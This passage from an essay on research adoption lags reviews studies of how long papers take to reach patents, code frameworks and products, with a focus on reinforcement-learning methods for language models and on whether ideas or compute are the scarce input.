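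*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) reports that, among its papers that a patent had already cited, the share cited within five years of publication rose from about 10 percent in the 1980s to 40 percent in the 2000s. Leaving out papers that no patent had cited yet is the mistake that turned 20 percent into 50 in the example above. Part of the rise may be real, but these figures can't show how much.

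*Interdisciplinary research and technological impact* (2020) avoids the mistake by calculating percentages of all papers, including those that no patent cited. In biochemistry and molecular biology, patents cited 5.6 percent of papers within five years of publication and 18.3 percent within fifteen. A five-year count would therefore have missed about 70 percent of the papers that patents cited within fifteen years.

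In human-computer interaction research, the lag seems to be getting longer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, found an average gap of 10.5 years between a patent and the papers it cites, and the gap was growing. However, counting back from the patent can make the lag appear to grow even when it hasn't. The field's main conferences began in the 1980s, so a patent from 1990 had only a few years of papers to cite, while one from 2018 had more than thirty.

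The length of the lag also depends on what counts as adoption. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, found that papers on topics such as fairness and privacy took about one year to reach code repositories and up to eight years to reach patents. They could not have found a lag much longer than eight years, because they studied papers from 2015 onwards and patents only up to 2022.

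### Tests within machine learning

*AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020) measured how widely new methods spread across datasets within two years of publication, and found that this spread increased over time. The fixed window makes this better evidence of faster adoption than a comparison of average lags. But some of the increase could reflect growth in the number of papers and datasets rather than earlier adoption.

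Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, studied how scientists use 62 language models, rather than methods for building them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, and use of those released in 2023 peaked after 1.5. The time to peak fell by 27 percent with each later release year. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could not have shown a peak at four years. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, which removes the slow cases but does not correct for them. But only five of the 62 models lacked a visible peak, and the trend weakened only modestly when she required longer observation, so the 2025 cutoff probably explains only part of the trend. A peak can also come early because a better model replaces the old one sooner, rather than because scientists adopt the old one faster.

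*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) is the most useful study for this question because it includes methods that were not adopted. It covers 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models. Only 37 of the methods reached any of the seven frameworks Pan checked, which are shared open-source programs that many developers use for this training.

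For the recent methods that the frameworks adopted, the median time from the first public version to a framework's main code was 30 days. Group sequence policy optimization, which limits updates for whole answers instead of single words, took three days in July 2025, and all seven frameworks now include it. Of the general methods proposed in 43 other papers that month, only two reached any framework.

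Pan also used a fixed window of 180 days. Over five quarters, the number of new papers rose from 72 to 386 per quarter, while the number whose methods were adopted within the window stayed between five and seven. The share adopted within the window therefore fell by four fifths, from 6.9 to 1.3 percent, even though the typical successful method spread within weeks. An average lag can't show this decline because it excludes methods that nobody adopts.

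Inclusion in a framework is weak evidence that a method has paid off, because the method may go unused. Pan read the technical reports of 13 large open models and found reported use of only eight of the 13 most widely included methods.

A method can also take years to come into general use after its first success. According to *Citations Are Late* (2026), the share of computer vision papers relying on hand-designed features fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 1 percent in 2019, while the share using deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79 percent. The study also shows that a measure based on a fixed window of five years of citations could not register AlexNet's effect before the end of 2017, although researchers were visibly disputing the old approach in papers by early 2013.

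### What could have made adoption faster

Affordable compute is a plausible cause. Anyone with a few modern graphics cards could try direct preference optimization on an existing model as soon as the paper came out. Pan's data suggest that compute still affects which methods succeed. Among papers from 2025, 41 percent of those whose methods got into a framework included training runs on models with at least 30 billion weights, compared with 10 percent of the others. The gap remained after Pan excluded papers from the companies that maintain the frameworks. Groups with large budgets may also have better engineers and connections, so the gap doesn't prove that testing at scale caused the adoption.

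Preprints and shared code must save some time, since no journal could have published group sequence policy optimization and passed it on to programmers within three days. But releasing code gave papers no visible advantage in Pan's sample, where 44 percent of both the included papers and the others had released training code. This comparison doesn't measure how much the whole field gained from shared code, because researchers who release no code can still build on other people's.

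Common frameworks better explain the fast adoption of small changes. Developers can switch on a method included in a framework by editing one line of settings. Methods that only changed a coefficient, limit or weight in the existing training formula made up 29 percent of the included methods and 9 percent of the rest. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, so an improvement to one usually works in another. The general machine learning library scikit-learn adds methods more slowly, usually waiting until a method is three years old and has 200 citations.

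More researchers should produce more good methods, but someone has to notice and test them. The number of new methods added to frameworks rose from three to ten per quarter during 2025, far less than the number of papers. Of 28 unmerged code contributions to the frameworks, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone who had merged code there before. The extra papers may also be worse on average, in which case a smaller share of their methods would merit adoption.

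The last explanation is that companies now often deploy methods they invented themselves. Barnett's list includes 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, five of them DeepSeek's own. By his dates, all five were less than a year old when the model came out, while the other twelve had a median age of 3.2 years. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since developers tend to cite their own work and other models had already used some of the twelve. Still, a company that develops a method for its next model doesn't need to persuade anyone else to adopt it. Bell Labs already had a similar advantage when it developed LeCun's digit reader, because it belonged to the same parent company as NCR, which installed the reader in banks.

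### Slow cases and old ideas

Long lags still occur. DeepSeek-V3 used warp specialization almost eleven years after the technique appeared in 2014. In warp specialization, some groups of threads on a graphics card fetch data while others calculate. DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing, published in 2021, in some of its early layers. Hash routing assigns words to sub-networks by a fixed formula, so the network doesn't have to learn the assignment. The Transformer and human-feedback training both appeared as preprints on 12 June 2017, but human-feedback training took three years longer to reach a mass product.

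Starting dates remain as disputable as they were for backpropagation. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* tentatively dates human-feedback training to the InstructGPT paper of 2022, which would cut its lag from more than five years to less than one. Researchers first used the method in 2017, to train simulated robots and Atari players, so that year is the better date for the core idea. The lag for mixture of experts is five years if counted from the sparse version of 2017, but 31 years if counted from the original version of 1991.

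Freethink argues that the mechanisms behind four breakthroughs (deep networks, Transformer language models, human feedback and reasoning models) arguably all existed by the 1990s, and that each success came from a new source of data. For reasoning models, that source is automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. But programmers had both long before REINFORCE was published in 1992, so the checkers can't explain why reasoning models came 32 years later. REINFORCE had lacked a good pre-trained model. Still, if we date breakthroughs by their oldest mechanisms, the time from publication to adoption has not shortened.

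Research on delayed recognition suggests that such revivals are unusual. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that the longer a paper goes almost uncited, the less likely it is to be recognized later, and that this chance falls rapidly. Most ignored work therefore stays ignored, and the famous papers with long lags are a small, unrepresentative group. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) found that the most extreme cases became important outside their original discipline, as Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors did. Neglect by scientists is also a poor predictor of neglect by industry. Among more than 850,000 biomedical papers, *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.09 between delayed recognition in other papers and delayed recognition in patents.

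### Are ideas or compute scarce now?

If a method pays off within months of publication, the idea was the last thing missing. By that reasoning, dropout in 2012 and direct preference optimization in 2023 could have paid off sooner if someone had thought of them a little earlier.

However, compute may have determined when these methods were needed. Most of the widely included methods in Pan's study address problems that appear in long or large training runs, such as instability in mixture-of-experts models. Researchers had no reason to solve these problems before such runs existed. If they find a solution soon after a problem appears, the lag between publication and adoption is short even though progress depends on compute.

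Ideas for small changes are not scarce. Pan counted nearly 1,600 in eighteen months. Some of the 1,561 that no framework included may be as good as the 37 that got in and lack only a convincing test on a large model. A laboratory could check by choosing 50 of them at random and testing each on a model with 30 billion weights. If several matched the adopted methods, the shortage would be of compute and attention for testing. If almost none did, good ideas would be scarce. Neither result would be much evidence about ideas as important as the Transformer, which are too rare to appear in a sample of 50.
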